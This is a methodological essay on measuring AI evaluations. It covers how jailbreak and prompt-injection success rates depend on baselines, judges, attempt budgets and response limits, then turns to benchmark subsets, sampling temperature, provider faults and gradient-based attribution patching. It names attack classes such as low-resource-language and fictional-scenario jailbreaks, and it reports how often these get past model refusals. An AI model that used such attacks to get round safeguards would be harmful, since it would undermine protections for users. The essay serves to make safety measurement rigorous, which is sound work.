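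A third re-analysis examined the baseline in a 2024 study by Chu and colleagues, who compared 17 jailbreaks on eight models. They counted a jailbreak's success within about 50 attempts but gave the baseline of unmodified requests only one. The baseline success rate on Llama 2 7B Chat was 0.31. Chouldechova and colleagues measured 0.83 when they sent the same unmodified requests 50 times each at a high temperature. In the original study, the best jailbreak scored 0.88 ± 0.04 on this model, and most of the others scored below 0.6. The two teams used different judges, so their figures are not directly comparable, but the result suggests that much of the success Chu and colleagues credited to the jailbreaks could have come from asking 50 times.

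The choice of test requests can also make a success rate invalid. Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 0.80 on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for requests about political activities, which OpenAI's policy restricted. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in that category against the policy and found that complying with one would clearly have broken it, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. A high success rate on these requests is therefore weak evidence that the model breaks the policy.

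### The same attacks under three judges

A judge can err by missing real successes or by flagging failures. If it catches a share TPR of the real successes (its true positive rate) and wrongly flags a share FPR of the failures (its false positive rate), the expected one-shot rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where α now stands for the true success rate. Suppose the true rate is 5%, and the judge catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 10% of failures. The measured rate will be about 14%, nearly three times too high. The error rates can also differ between models and between attacks, in which case the judge can change a ranking. In one published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a rule-based judge gave an attack 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%.

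*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, from October 2026, tests this more systematically. Its researchers ran eight attacks on three models (Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B) with the same 50 requests, and used three judging procedures:

- Keyword matching counts a response as a success if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases.
- A fine-tuned classifier gives each response a risk score. A separate model chooses which response it sees when there are several.
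- A larger model, Qwen3-30B, follows the written instructions of StrongREJECT, a scoring scheme that asks whether the response refuses and how specific and convincing it is.

Attacks that use low-resource languages (those with little training text) succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) under keyword matching, 94 under the classifier and four (2.7%) under Qwen3-30B. This attack class ranked first of eight under keyword matching and the classifier, but last under Qwen3-30B. The researchers read the 50 final responses that the classifier's selection step picked for Vicuna and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English, which doesn't help the attacker but contains no refusal phrase.

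The gap between two judges can depend on the attack. The classifier counted no successes for a fictional-scenario attack, while Qwen3-30B counted 56 out of 150. Keyword matching can understate the success rate as well as inflate it. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a persuasion-based attack that scored zero on every model under keyword matching and up to 0.43 under a judge designed to filter out unreliable content.

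A second experiment changed how many attempts two attacks could make on Vicuna, with Qwen3-30B as the judge. Under the original settings, a rewriting attack ran five separate searches and could generate up to 25 responses per goal, while the fictional-scenario attack got one response. Their success rates were 64% and 32%, respectively. When the researchers allowed each attack five responses per goal, the rewriting attack's success rate fell to 16% and the fictional-scenario attack's rose to 66%. The change also cut the rewriting attack from five searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

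The judges also disagreed in the earlier experiment in which Llama 2 answered each unmodified request 100 times. With one response per request, none of the three judges found a success. With 100 responses, the success rate was 100% under keyword matching, 80% under the classifier and 50% under Qwen3-30B. The 100% figure means only that every request got at least one response without a listed refusal phrase, and some of those responses were incoherent. The Qwen3-30B figure is fairly close to the researchers' informal estimate of 42%.

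The study is small, covering three open models with at most eight billion parameters each. The researchers neither repeated the full experiment nor tested for statistical significance. Without a full set of human labels, they can show that the judges disagree but not how often each is wrong. Two of the attacks also used Qwen3-30B while constructing their prompts, which may have affected its verdicts on those attacks. The drop from 96.0% to 2.7% is too large for these limitations to explain, but smaller differences in the results are less reliable.

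A tier statement for the last experiment could read: "Half of 50 unmodified requests succeeded at least once in 100 responses from Llama 2 7B at temperature 0.8. Qwen3-30B judged the responses using StrongREJECT instructions, and its judgments were not validated against human labels."

### Validating a judge

Developers usually validate judges by measuring agreement with human raters on a fixed test set, and agreement is often high. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested whether judges also agree with humans on the responses that attacks produce. The researchers ran five attacks on four open models and collected 6,642 responses that one automated judge had flagged as harmful. Human labellers considered only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless the wrong way round.) The researchers then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers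 of harmful and harmless responses, and on average these judges did only slightly better than chance. Combining several judges did not help much, because they often made the same mistakes.

"Near chance" describes the judges' accuracy only on responses that a judge had already flagged, since the researchers labelled no others. This left out the great majority of plain refusals. Judges presumably get most of those right, so their accuracy over all responses would be much higher. The researchers also couldn't measure how many harmful responses the first judge missed. But a best-of-many rate depends on flagged responses, since one is enough to count the goal as achieved.

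False positives inflated the success rate most for an attack that generates very many responses and keeps whichever looks most harmful. In the example the paper highlights, this attack had the highest reported success rate, but it had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged responses that were really harmful. This correction is rough, because a goal with many flagged responses is more likely to include a real success than a goal with one. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged responses per goal before counting a success.

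If evaluators know a judge's error rates, they can correct a one-shot rate more exactly by rearranging the formula above:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

In the earlier example, (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) gives the true 5%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to estimate the error rates from a calibration set, a sample of responses that both humans and the judge have scored. The confidence interval should also include the sampling error from this calibration set.

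The calibration must also fit the responses being judged. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming that one calibration works for every model, and advises researchers to report how much the judge's quality differs between the models they compare. When two models are nearly tied, even a modest bias left after calibration can put the wrong one ahead. Chouldechova and colleagues ask for judge error rates broken down by target model and by attack. Measuring these rates takes far more human labelling than a single agreement score does, and automated judges were meant to avoid that work. A compromise is to label a sample from each combination of model and attack that matters to the conclusion.

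### Matching the budgets

Researchers can compare attacks on image classifiers on equal terms by limiting how much each attack may alter the image. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox for testing attacks, points out that language models have no obvious equivalent, because a realistic attacker can write almost anything. Several proposals from 2026 limit or measure the attacker's effort instead.

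He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, count calls to the target model. Every attack that works through prompts alone must make these calls, outsiders can count them exactly, and providers restrict them through rate limits and account suspensions. The team re-ran 11 published attacks with up to 100 calls per request and found that rankings depended on the number of calls allowed. On Llama 3.1 8B, an attack in which another model writes the prompts had a higher success rate than a random-perturbation attack with five calls (60.5% vs. 43.5%), but a lower one with 100 calls (91.5% vs. 96.0%). Averaged over five target models, the random-perturbation attack also beat six of the seven attacks that use another model to write prompts.

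The second ranking may be partly due to the judge. He and colleagues used one automated judge throughout and stopped at the first response it flagged, so there were more chances for a false positive at 100 calls than at five. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that the success rate was most inflated for random perturbation with repeated sampling. Matching the budgets makes the estimands comparable but doesn't correct the judge's errors.

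A limit on target calls also ignores other costs. Some attacks need few calls to the target because they make many calls to a model of their own, and He and colleagues report those separately. They acknowledge that their protocol leaves out price, response length and the human work of writing templates. Other proposals draw the line elsewhere:

- *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) gives all attacks within the same subcategory an equal number of queries, citing the cost of queries and the risk of detection.
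- *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) counts the total computation spent, and finds that the cost of an attack on one model can differ about fivefold between categories of harm. He and colleagues object that outsiders can't measure the computation inside a closed model.
- *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the dollars an attacker would expect to spend before finding a jailbreak that works on a set share of the requests in one domain. Where its tests found none, it reports a lower limit, such as "more than $14,200", at 95% confidence.

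The dollar figure is the easiest of these to relate to a real threat, but it depends on current prices and on assumptions about how cleverly the attacker searches.

Success rates also depend on the attack's own settings. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tested nine configurations of one iterative attack on Mistral 7B. The best configuration succeeded on 69% of requests, the average was 39.7%, and 88% of requests succeeded under at least one configuration. For an encoding-based attack with 36 configurations, the corresponding figures were 81%, 16% and 100%. They recommend reporting all three numbers and a sensitivity measure, which is the best rate minus the average, divided by the best. This measure is 0.425 for the first attack and 0.80 for the second.

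The average success rate depends on which configurations the researchers include, so adding a few configurations that almost never work lowers it. The "at least one configuration" rate allows the attack 36 attempts, while the best configuration's rate allows only one, so the extra attempts may explain some of the gap. Running the best configuration 36 times would show how much.

### Attackers who ignore the budget

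One objection to matched budgets is that real attackers don't keep to them. They make as many attempts as their resources allow, switch methods freely and need only one success. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which tests defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, follows standard practice in security research by assuming an attacker with a large amount of computing power. On this view, a limit of 20 or 100 queries makes a defence look stronger than it is. Maple and colleagues consider a related objection, that the best configuration is the right one to report because it shows what an attacker can do. They agree that it should be reported, but answer that an attacker can achieve more by combining configurations.

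The objection is right about claims that a defence holds. A single verified success refutes such a claim, however much effort the attacker needed, and capping that effort would only hide the success. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this use of testing from their argument because its purpose is to find examples rather than estimate a rate.

It is much weaker against comparisons. If one attack gets 392 attempts and another gets one, the result doesn't show which one a well-funded attacker should prefer. Removing the limit doesn't help. Any request with a fixed chance of success above zero will almost certainly succeed eventually, so with unlimited attempts many different models would score close to 100%. The models differ in how quickly the success rate rises with more attempts and in what each attempt costs. Limits on calls are also realistic for models available only through a provider,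 though not for models whose weights an attacker can download.

Evaluators can best address both concerns by reporting the success rate at several numbers of attempts, up to the most they can run. Some developers already do this for prompt injection. VentureBeat compared four companies' safety documents and found that Anthropic's May 2026 document gave rates for Claude Opus 4.8 at 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark, and at 1 and 200 attempts for coding and computer use. OpenAI's document for GPT-5.5 gave a single score.

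Single scores are easy to misread beside such a series. In August 2026, OpenAI reported an average success rate of 3.77% for indirect prompt injections against GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* explains that this is a percentage of attack attempts. The closer comparison is with Claude Opus 4.5's single-attempt rate of 4.7%, although that comes from a different set of attacks. Comparing 3.77% with the 63% that The Decoder reported for Opus 4.5 at 100 attempts would make Opus 4.5 look about 17 times as vulnerable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

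## Tests on fewer questions, one response per prompt, or cut-off responses

Many safety tests involve no attacker. An evaluator sends a model a list of prompts and reports the share that the model refused or answered correctly. The reference procedure would ask the model every relevant question many times and let it finish each response. Evaluators save money by asking fewer questions, collecting one response to each, or limiting response length. Some of these shortcuts add only sampling error, and a simple formula gives its size. Others add bias, and a length limit can cut off responses without the evaluator noticing.

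### The margin of error for a random subset

When an evaluator draws n questions at random and a share p of the responses pass, the *standard error*, which is roughly the typical distance between the measured share and the true one, is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to each side of the estimate. If a chatbot refuses 86% of 50 prompts, the standard error is √(0.86 × 0.14 / 50), or 4.9 percentage points, and the interval runs from about 76% to 96%. At the same refusal rate on 500 prompts, the standard error is 1.6 points and the interval runs from 83% to 89%. Ten times as many prompts reduce the standard error only by a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

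This formula treats the questions as a sample from an unlimited population. If the goal is to estimate the score on one benchmark of N questions, the evaluator can multiply the standard error by √((N − n)/(N − 1)). This factor is 0.95 for 50 questions out of 500, which hardly changes the error, and 0.45 for 400 out of 500, which more than halves it. The factor is zero when the evaluator runs every question, but a full run still leaves sampling error if the claim is about the wider population of similar questions.

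Random subsets of a benchmark's questions approximate the full score well in practice. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared subset scores with full scores on 70 benchmarks. On the 44 text benchmarks, the score on a random tenth of the questions differed from the full score by 3.2 points on average, and the score on a random fifth differed by 2.1. On ten benchmarks for AI agents, the corresponding errors were 5.5 and 3.7 points.

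Most draws did better than these averages, but a few did much worse, and a bad draw tends to affect every model at once. Models with similar designs and training data find the same questions hard, so an unusually easy subset raises all their scores together. If σ is the standard deviation of a model's score on a single question and ρ is the average correlation between models, the shift that M models share has a standard deviation of about

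σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M) / √n

when the subset is a small part of the benchmark. Take σ = 0.4, ρ = 0.25 and n = 100. A single model's score has a standard error of 4 points. Averaging over more and more models brings the shared shift down to 2 points but no further.

The shared shift largely cancels when two models answer the same questions, so it matters much less in comparisons. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) therefore recommends computing the difference between models question by question, among other ways to reduce variance. If two models each score 80% on 500 questions and their results correlate at 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 1.8 percentage points when they share the questions and 2.5 points when each gets its own random set.

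### Subsets chosen with the help of older models

Instead of drawing questions at random, an evaluator can pick ones that seem representative. Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, picked 100 of the 14,000 questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and estimated models' scores on the whole exam with an average error below 2 points. By the formula above, a random 100 questions would miss the score of a model with 65% accuracy by about 3.8 points on average. Their most developed method works as follows:

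1. Collect the answers that earlier models gave to every question.
2. Fit a formula in which the chance of a correct answer is 1/(1 + exp(−α·θ + β)). Here θ describes the model's abilities, α describes the abilities that the question calls for, and β is the question's difficulty. Exam designers call this *item response theory*.
3. Group questions with similar α and β, keep one from each group, and weight it by the size of its group.
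4. Run the new model on the questions kept, estimate its θ, and use that to predict its answers to all the others.

The method saves money only if new models tend to struggle with the same questions as old ones. Polo and colleagues warned that a simpler version, which groups questions only by how earlier models answered them, could fail when the patterns in models' answers change over time. They expected item response theory to be less affected by such changes.

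Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with full results from at least 84 models on each. When they split the models at random into old and new, the methods worked. With 50 questions, a plain random sample missed the full score by 4.8 points on average, a *tinyBenchmarks* method missed it by 3.3, and the best method missed it by 2.7. They then let the methods learn only from the weaker half of the models and predict the scores of the top 30%, which is closer to what happens when a developer tests a new release. The average errors, in percentage points, were:

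| Method | 50 questions | 100 questions | 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.6 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| *tinyBenchmarks* method | 4.7 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Regression on older models' scores | 13.6 | 12.1 | 11.1 |
| Best regression from 10,000 random subsets | 12.8 | 11.8 | 11.1 |
| Prediction with a correction | 4.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |

The random sample's error falls by more than half when the sample is four times larger, as sampling error should. The regressions stay more than 11 points off because they are biased. They were fitted to weak models, and the relationship between a score on these questions and the full score is different for stronger models. The last of these regressions had been the most accurate method in the earlier test.

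The method in the last row also uses older models, but it checks its predictions against the questions that the new model answered. Its estimate is

average score on tested questions + (1 − n/N) × (average prediction for untested questions − average prediction for tested questions).

Useless predictions leave the estimate centred close to the true score, because the two averages in the brackets then differ only by chance. Good predictions reduce the sampling error, though the gain was small for stronger models and almost vanished at 200 questions.

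Zhang and colleagues also conclude that a random sample twice as large is more accurate than every method, even when the old and new models are similar. Their averages support this when the new models are stronger, but not when they are similar. For similar models, estimates from 100 random questions were off by 3.3 points on average, while the best method's estimates from 50 questions were off by 2.7.

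Results from 2026 mostly support the view that random sampling is hard to beat for new models, though the gaps are smaller. When Ling, Zhong and colleagues built subsets from older models and tested them on newer ones, random sampling had an average error of 2.0 points and the *tinyBenchmarks* method 2.3. Their own method had an error of 1.7 points. It draws 128 random subsets and keeps the one on which a few inexpensive models score closest to their average over a larger pool. Their main experiments gave each method only five older models to learn from, and some of the rival methods improve with hundreds. In *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of 119 papers on shrinking benchmarks, Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) also say that random sampling can remain competitive when models change a lot, but they cite Zhang and colleagues, so this is not a separate finding.

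*Less is more* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. Its method needs no results from older models. It uses a language model trained on telecommunications text to find and remove redundant questions from a telecommunications benchmark. The remaining 10% of the questions kept the models in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.98), changed accuracy by less than 2% on average, and did better than random sampling. However, this result covers only one benchmark in one field, and a particular model's score can be far off even when the ranking barely changes.

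A new model's refusal rate is probably hard to predict from older models, because developers change safety training between releases to alter which prompts a model refuses. An evaluator who uses a predicted score should therefore name the older models used to predict it. For a score from a random subset of questions, the evaluator needs to report only the subset's size and a margin of error.

### Questions that would not run

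Sometimes a score covers only a subset of the questions because the rest could not be run. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* reported that the model scored 54.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. That score omitted 23 problems whose solutions could not run on OpenAI's infrastructure. The announcement lists all 23 and says the score would be 52.1% if they counted as failures.

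That disclosure is a good tier statement. Counting all 23 as successes would give 56.7%, so the score on the full set must lie between 52.1% and 56.7%, regardless of why the problems would not run. The formula for a random subset would put the score within about one point of 54.6%, but that margin is valid only if the missing problems are a random selection. Problems that break the infrastructure may well be unusual in other ways.

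Other evaluators left out different numbers of problems. According to the research group Epoch AI's guide to the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch runs 484 of the 500 problems, OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and all 500 for later models. A table that lists these scores side by side mixes different tests, and a gap of a point or two could come entirely from the omissions. The possible effect grows as models improve. A model that solves 75% of 477 problems might have solved only 71.6% of the full 500. OpenAI has since stopped relying on the benchmark for a different reason. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated, meaning its problems have leaked into models' training data.

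### One response per prompt

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates *data noise*, which comes from the choice of questions, from *prediction noise*, which comes from randomness in the responses. Suppose the model refuses prompt i with probability p<sub>i</sub>, and the evaluator collects r responses to each of n prompts. The variance of the measured refusal rate (the square of its standard error) is

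(D + P/r) / n,

where D is the variance of p<sub>i</sub> across prompts and P is the average of p<sub>i</sub>(1 − p<sub>i</sub>). With one response per prompt, D and P add up to p(1 − p), so the usual formula already covers both kinds of noise.

Collecting more responses per prompt reduces only P's contribution to the standard error. Suppose the overall refusal rate is 80%, D is 0.12 and P is 0.04. With 500 prompts and one response each, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points. Collecting five responses per prompt costs five times as much and lowers it to 1.6 points, while spending the same money on 2,500 different prompts with one response each lowers it to 0.8. An evaluator who wants an overall rate and can get more prompts should therefore usually add prompts. Repeated responses are worth the money when the list of prompts is fixed, or when the evaluator wants to know which prompts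 the model fails to refuse.

*The Instability of Safety* measures how often the verdict on a prompt changes from one response to the next. Its author, Erik Larsen, sent 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using four temperatures and five random seeds at each, which gave 20 responses per prompt for each model and 70,080 in total. A judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received more than one label.

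This percentage depends on the number of responses, just as an attack's success rate depends on the number of attempts. It also depends on how partial compliance is labelled. Averaged over the four models, it was 24.9%, but it fell to 17.8% when partial compliance counted as compliance and to 11.4% when it counted as refusal. Instability also varied by type of request. Among 112 requests that appeared to involve copyright, 89% were unstable by Larsen's threshold (fewer than 16 of the 20 labels agreed), while none of the 15 that mentioned self-harm were.

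For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen also measured how often a smaller number of responses gives the same verdict as the majority of all five responses at the same temperature:

| Temperature | One response | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1.0 | 90.3% | 94.8% |

The 92.5% agreement given earlier for this model comes from pooling all 20 responses across the four temperatures. All these figures are somewhat higher than they would be against a majority of fresh responses, because the majority used here includes the responses being compared with it.

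Some of the instability comes from the judge. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical responses to each of 154 prompts, but the judge still gave mixed labels on nine of those prompts. Larsen ran this judge at its default temperature of 1.0, which probably contributed.

### What temperature zero measures

Temperature zero gives the steadiest results in the table, which makes it useful to an evaluator who can collect only one response, but it changes how the model chooses words. At temperature T, the probability of each possible next word is proportional to exp(s/T), where s is the model's score for that word. If two words have probabilities of 60% and 40% at temperature 1, they have about 69% and 31% at temperature 0.5, and at temperature zero the model always chooses the more likely word.

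Suppose a company runs its chatbot at temperature 1, and the chatbot complies with each of 100 harmful prompts 10% of the time. A test at temperature zero could record no compliance. Repeating the test would give nearly the same result, because almost no sampling error from the responses remains, but that result would be 10 percentage points below the rate users would see.

The bias can also go the other way. In Larsen's data, temperature 1.0 had the lowest share of responses labelled as compliance (3.0%), even though labels changed more often there than at temperature zero. Larsen suggests that some high-temperature responses may have been too incoherent to help anyone. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the figure at temperature zero overstates compliance, or that it understates it.

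*Adding Error Bars to Evals* advises against changing the temperature to reduce variance, but many evaluators have changed it for convenience. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test of attacks and refusals, followed earlier work in always taking the most probable word, to make evaluation more efficient. This setting is right for a product that also runs at temperature zero, and Larsen recommends low temperatures for safety-critical products. For any other product, the evaluator should test at the temperature users will get and accept the extra noise.

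### When a test finds no failures

The standard error formula breaks down when every response passes. The measured failure rate is zero, so p(1 − p) is zero as well, and the confidence interval shrinks to a single point. A different calculation gives a useful limit. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>. The largest f that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean result is

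f = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup> ≈ 3/n.

A test with no failures in 100 trials is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 2.95%. At that rate, if users sent a million such requests a day, the model would fail about 30,000 times a day. An evaluator who wants to show, at the same confidence level, that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 trials without a failure.

The trials must be independent draws from whatever the claim covers. One response to each of 100 randomly chosen prompts gives an upper limit on the average failure rate over all such prompts, while 100 responses to one prompt give a limit for that prompt alone. Ten responses to each of ten prompts are an intermediate case. If each prompt always gets the same verdict, those 100 responses count as only ten trials, and the limit is 26%. For the same reason, repeating prompts at temperature zero adds almost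 no evidence. The limit also assumes that the judge catches every failure. If it catches only 80% of them, the limit from 100 clean trials rises from 2.95% to about 3.7%.

This calculation isn't valid for a curated subset, because the selection may have removed the kinds of prompt on which the model fails. The studies of benchmark prediction measured how well subsets recover average scores, and a subset can recover the average well while missing a rare failure.

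### Cut-off responses

Every evaluation sets a maximum response length, usually in tokens. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika and colleagues found that changing this limit could move attack success rates by up to 30% when the judge looked for refusal phrases. Earlier papers used different limits, so their rates were not comparable. Mazeika and colleagues fixed the limit at 512 tokens and introduced a judge less sensitive to length.

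Cutting off responses can make a judge count too many successes or too few, depending on the judge and on where the important part of the response lies. If a model begins to comply and then refuses, a short limit cuts off the refusal, and a judge that looks for refusal phrases will count a success. If the model refuses first and then complies, a short limit cuts off the harmful content, and any judge is likely to count a refusal. Mazeika and colleagues included responses of the second kind in their checks for judges, and many of the judges in use at the time did badly on the checks. A judge can only catch such a response if the evaluator lets the model finish it.

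A token limit that was generous in 2024 can be far too short for a reasoning model, which may write thousands of tokens before it answers. Epoch AI compared companies that run open models for customers and found that gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper test on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Epoch dropped providers with lower limits. Larsen's limit of 512 tokens may be adequate for short refusals, but it could stop a reasoning model before it answers.

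### The same model from different providers

Epoch ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond, changing only the provider, and averaged four runs for each. Scores differed between providers for every model, and newer models fared worse than established ones. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports from Epoch's chart that GLM-4.6 scored around 80% through some providers and below 40% through others.

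Sampling error can't explain a gap of 40 points. On 198 questions, a score of 80% has a standard error of 2.8 points for a single run. When Epoch varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss instead, scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not statistically significant. Epoch also found that developers' published scores on this benchmark match those from independent runs. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) describes a comparison in which the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran gpt-oss-120b 32 times on a mathematics exam through each provider and also found surprising differences.

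Epoch traced its differences to several faults:

- Some providers had lower token limits than they advertised, so they cut responses short even when Epoch had requested a higher limit.
- Some returned empty or cut-off responses that had not reached any stated limit.
- Some rejected requests because too many had arrived.
- One provider did not receive the setting for how much the model should reason, so all three levels performed the same.

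Epoch retried failed requests up to three times and scored those that still failed as wrong answers. It chose this rule to compare providers, but normally removes such errors before publishing a model's score. The 40-point gap therefore reflects the reliability of the service as well as the quality of the responses.

The same faults could distort a safety test in either direction. Suppose an attack succeeds on 20% of requests, but 10% of all responses arrive empty, regardless of what the model would have written. A judge that looks for refusal phrases counts every empty response as a success, so the measured rate is 28%. A judge that requires harmful content counts the empty responses as failures and gives 18%.

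Interfaces usually return a code for why a response ended, which an evaluator can use to count the responses that hit the limit. The code may not reveal every fault that Epoch found, so the evaluator should also check response lengths and read some of the shortest responses. If the report states how many responses were cut off, empty or missing, readers can recompute the score with all of them counted as passes and then with all counted as failures. OpenAI's list of 23 problems makes this possible for GPT-4.1.

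## Gradient estimates in place of direct interventions on model components

To learn how a language model produces some behaviour, researchers usually start by ranking its components by how much each one affects that behaviour. A component can be an *attention head*, which moves information between words, a *neuron*, which processes one word at a time, or an *edge*, which connects two components. The trusted method is to alter one component at a time and see how the output changes. Large models have too many components for that, so researchers often use gradients to estimate all the effects at once. These estimates are nearly perfect on some models but almost unrelated to the real effects on others, and readers can't tell which is the case from the ranking alone.

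### Patching one activation at a time

An *activation* is the number, or list of numbers, that a component outputs while the model processes a prompt. Activation patching replaces one activation with its value from another prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome":

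1. Choose a second prompt that differs in one respect, such as "The Louvre is in".
2. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
3. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one.
4. Record how much a chosen metric has changed, such as the gap between the model's scores for "Rome" and "Paris".
5. Repeat for every component.

A large change means the component carries information about which landmark the prompt names. The test can't detect components that respond identically to both prompts, such as those that encode only that the sentence is about a place.

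The quantity to estimate is the effect of the swap on the metric, averaged over the prompt pairs of interest. Activation patching is the reference procedure because it measures this effect exactly for each pair tested, but the result depends on the direction of the swap. Suppose a behaviour needs both component A and component B. Copying A's activation from the normal (clean) run into the altered (corrupted) run does not restore the behaviour, because B is still corrupted. Copying A's corrupted activation into the clean run breaks the behaviour. If either component is enough on its own, the first swap restores the behaviour and the second leaves it intact.

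Step 3 needs a full forward pass (one run of the model) for every component on every prompt pair. GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, has 144 attention heads. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in the same model, so patching every edge on 100 prompt pairs would take more than three million passes. Larger models have more components, and each pass takes longer.

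### The first-order estimate and what it omits

Let M(a) be the metric as a function of one component's activation a, and let the patch change a to a + δ. Taylor's theorem splits the effect of the patch into three parts:

M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M · δ + ½ δ<sup>T</sup>Hδ + Φ

The gradient ∇M gives the rate at which the metric M changes as each number in a changes. The Hessian H describes the curvature of M, which is how the gradient itself changes. The remainder Φ covers everything else. Attribution patching, which the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda described in 2023, keeps only the gradient term ∇M · δ.

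Two forward passes give δ for every component, and one backward pass (the calculation that produces gradients) gives every ∇M. The amount of computation is therefore about the same for ten components as for ten thousand. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that scoring all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small on 100 examples took 1.6 seconds.

In a simple example, the first-order estimate fails for M(a) = a<sup>2</sup> when a patch moves a from 1 to −1. The metric is 1 before and after, so the true effect is 0. The gradient at a = 1 is 2 and δ is −2, so the first-order estimate is −4. The second derivative is 2, so the omitted second-order term is ½ × (−2) × 2 × (−2) = 4, and adding it gives the correct effect of 0. Φ is zero because M has no terms above second order.

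The estimate also depends on where the researcher takes the gradient. If the patch moves a from 0 to 1, the gradient at the start is 0, so the estimated effect is 0, though the true effect is 1. If the patch moves a from 1 to 0, the estimate is −2, though the true effect is −1. Some researchers measure a patch's effect with KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities move from their original values. Before the patch, this divergence is at its minimum of zero, so every gradient is zero. Attribution patching would then score every component at zero, while activation patching would work normally.

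### Procedures between the two

*Integrated gradients* averages the gradient over several points along the path from a to a + δ. In the toy case the gradient falls steadily from 2 to −2, so the average is 0, which is correct. A *second-order correction* instead adds the term ½ δ<sup>T</sup>Hδ. There is no need to build H, which has a million entries for an activation of a thousand numbers, because a second backward pass can compute Hδ directly.

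In the table, N is the number of components, and S is the number of points at which integrated gradients takes the gradient.

| Procedure | Work per prompt pair | Sources of error |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | One forward pass per component | None for that patch and metric |
| Integrated gradients, one component at a time | S × N forward and backward passes | Too few points |
| Integrated gradients, all components together | S forward and backward passes | Too few points; interactions between components |
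| Second-order correction, all components together | About three times attribution patching | Higher-order terms; interactions between components |
| Attribution patching | Two forward passes and one backward pass | All curvature |

The method in the second row takes more compute than the reference procedure. On Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 attention heads, ten points per head require 10,240 backward passes per prompt, compared with 1,024 forward passes for direct patching. Zhang and Wang use this version as a standard of accuracy and estimate that it would take about 25 GPU-days per task at that size. The version that takes less compute moves all the components together, so it measures a different quantity, in which each component's score includes the effects of the others moving with it.

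The second-order correction has the same ambiguity. An appendix to Zhang and Wang's paper describes one joint calculation for all components, which keeps the compute low. Each component's share of the result would then include terms for its interactions with the others, which don't appear in the formula for a single patch. Leaving those terms out requires a separate calculation for each component, so the compute grows with N again. Zhang and Wang computed isolated scores for their tests on a public benchmark of circuits.

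### Weak agreement with patching, good agreement with known circuits

In the first large test of attribution patching on edges, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) used both attribution patching and activation patching to score the edges of a small model that completes Python documentation. The scores agreed weakly, with an R<sup>2</sup> of 0.27, meaning that a straight-line fit from one set explained 27% of the variation in the other.

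Researchers used attribution patching to rank edges on three tasks whose circuits had already been worked out by hand. They compared it with ACDC, a slower search that patches edges and prunes the ones that hardly matter. Attribution patching recovered the known circuits better on two of the three tasks, and better on average.

Both results can be true because recovering a circuit requires only that its edges score higher than the rest. Suppose three circuit edges have true effects of 1, 2 and 9 and estimated effects of 8, 3 and 2, while three other edges have true and estimated effects of zero. The R<sup>2</sup> between true and estimated effects is about 0.01, but any cut-off between 0 and 2 selects the right three edges. The estimates rank those three edges in reverse order, so a claim based on them about which edge matters most would be false.

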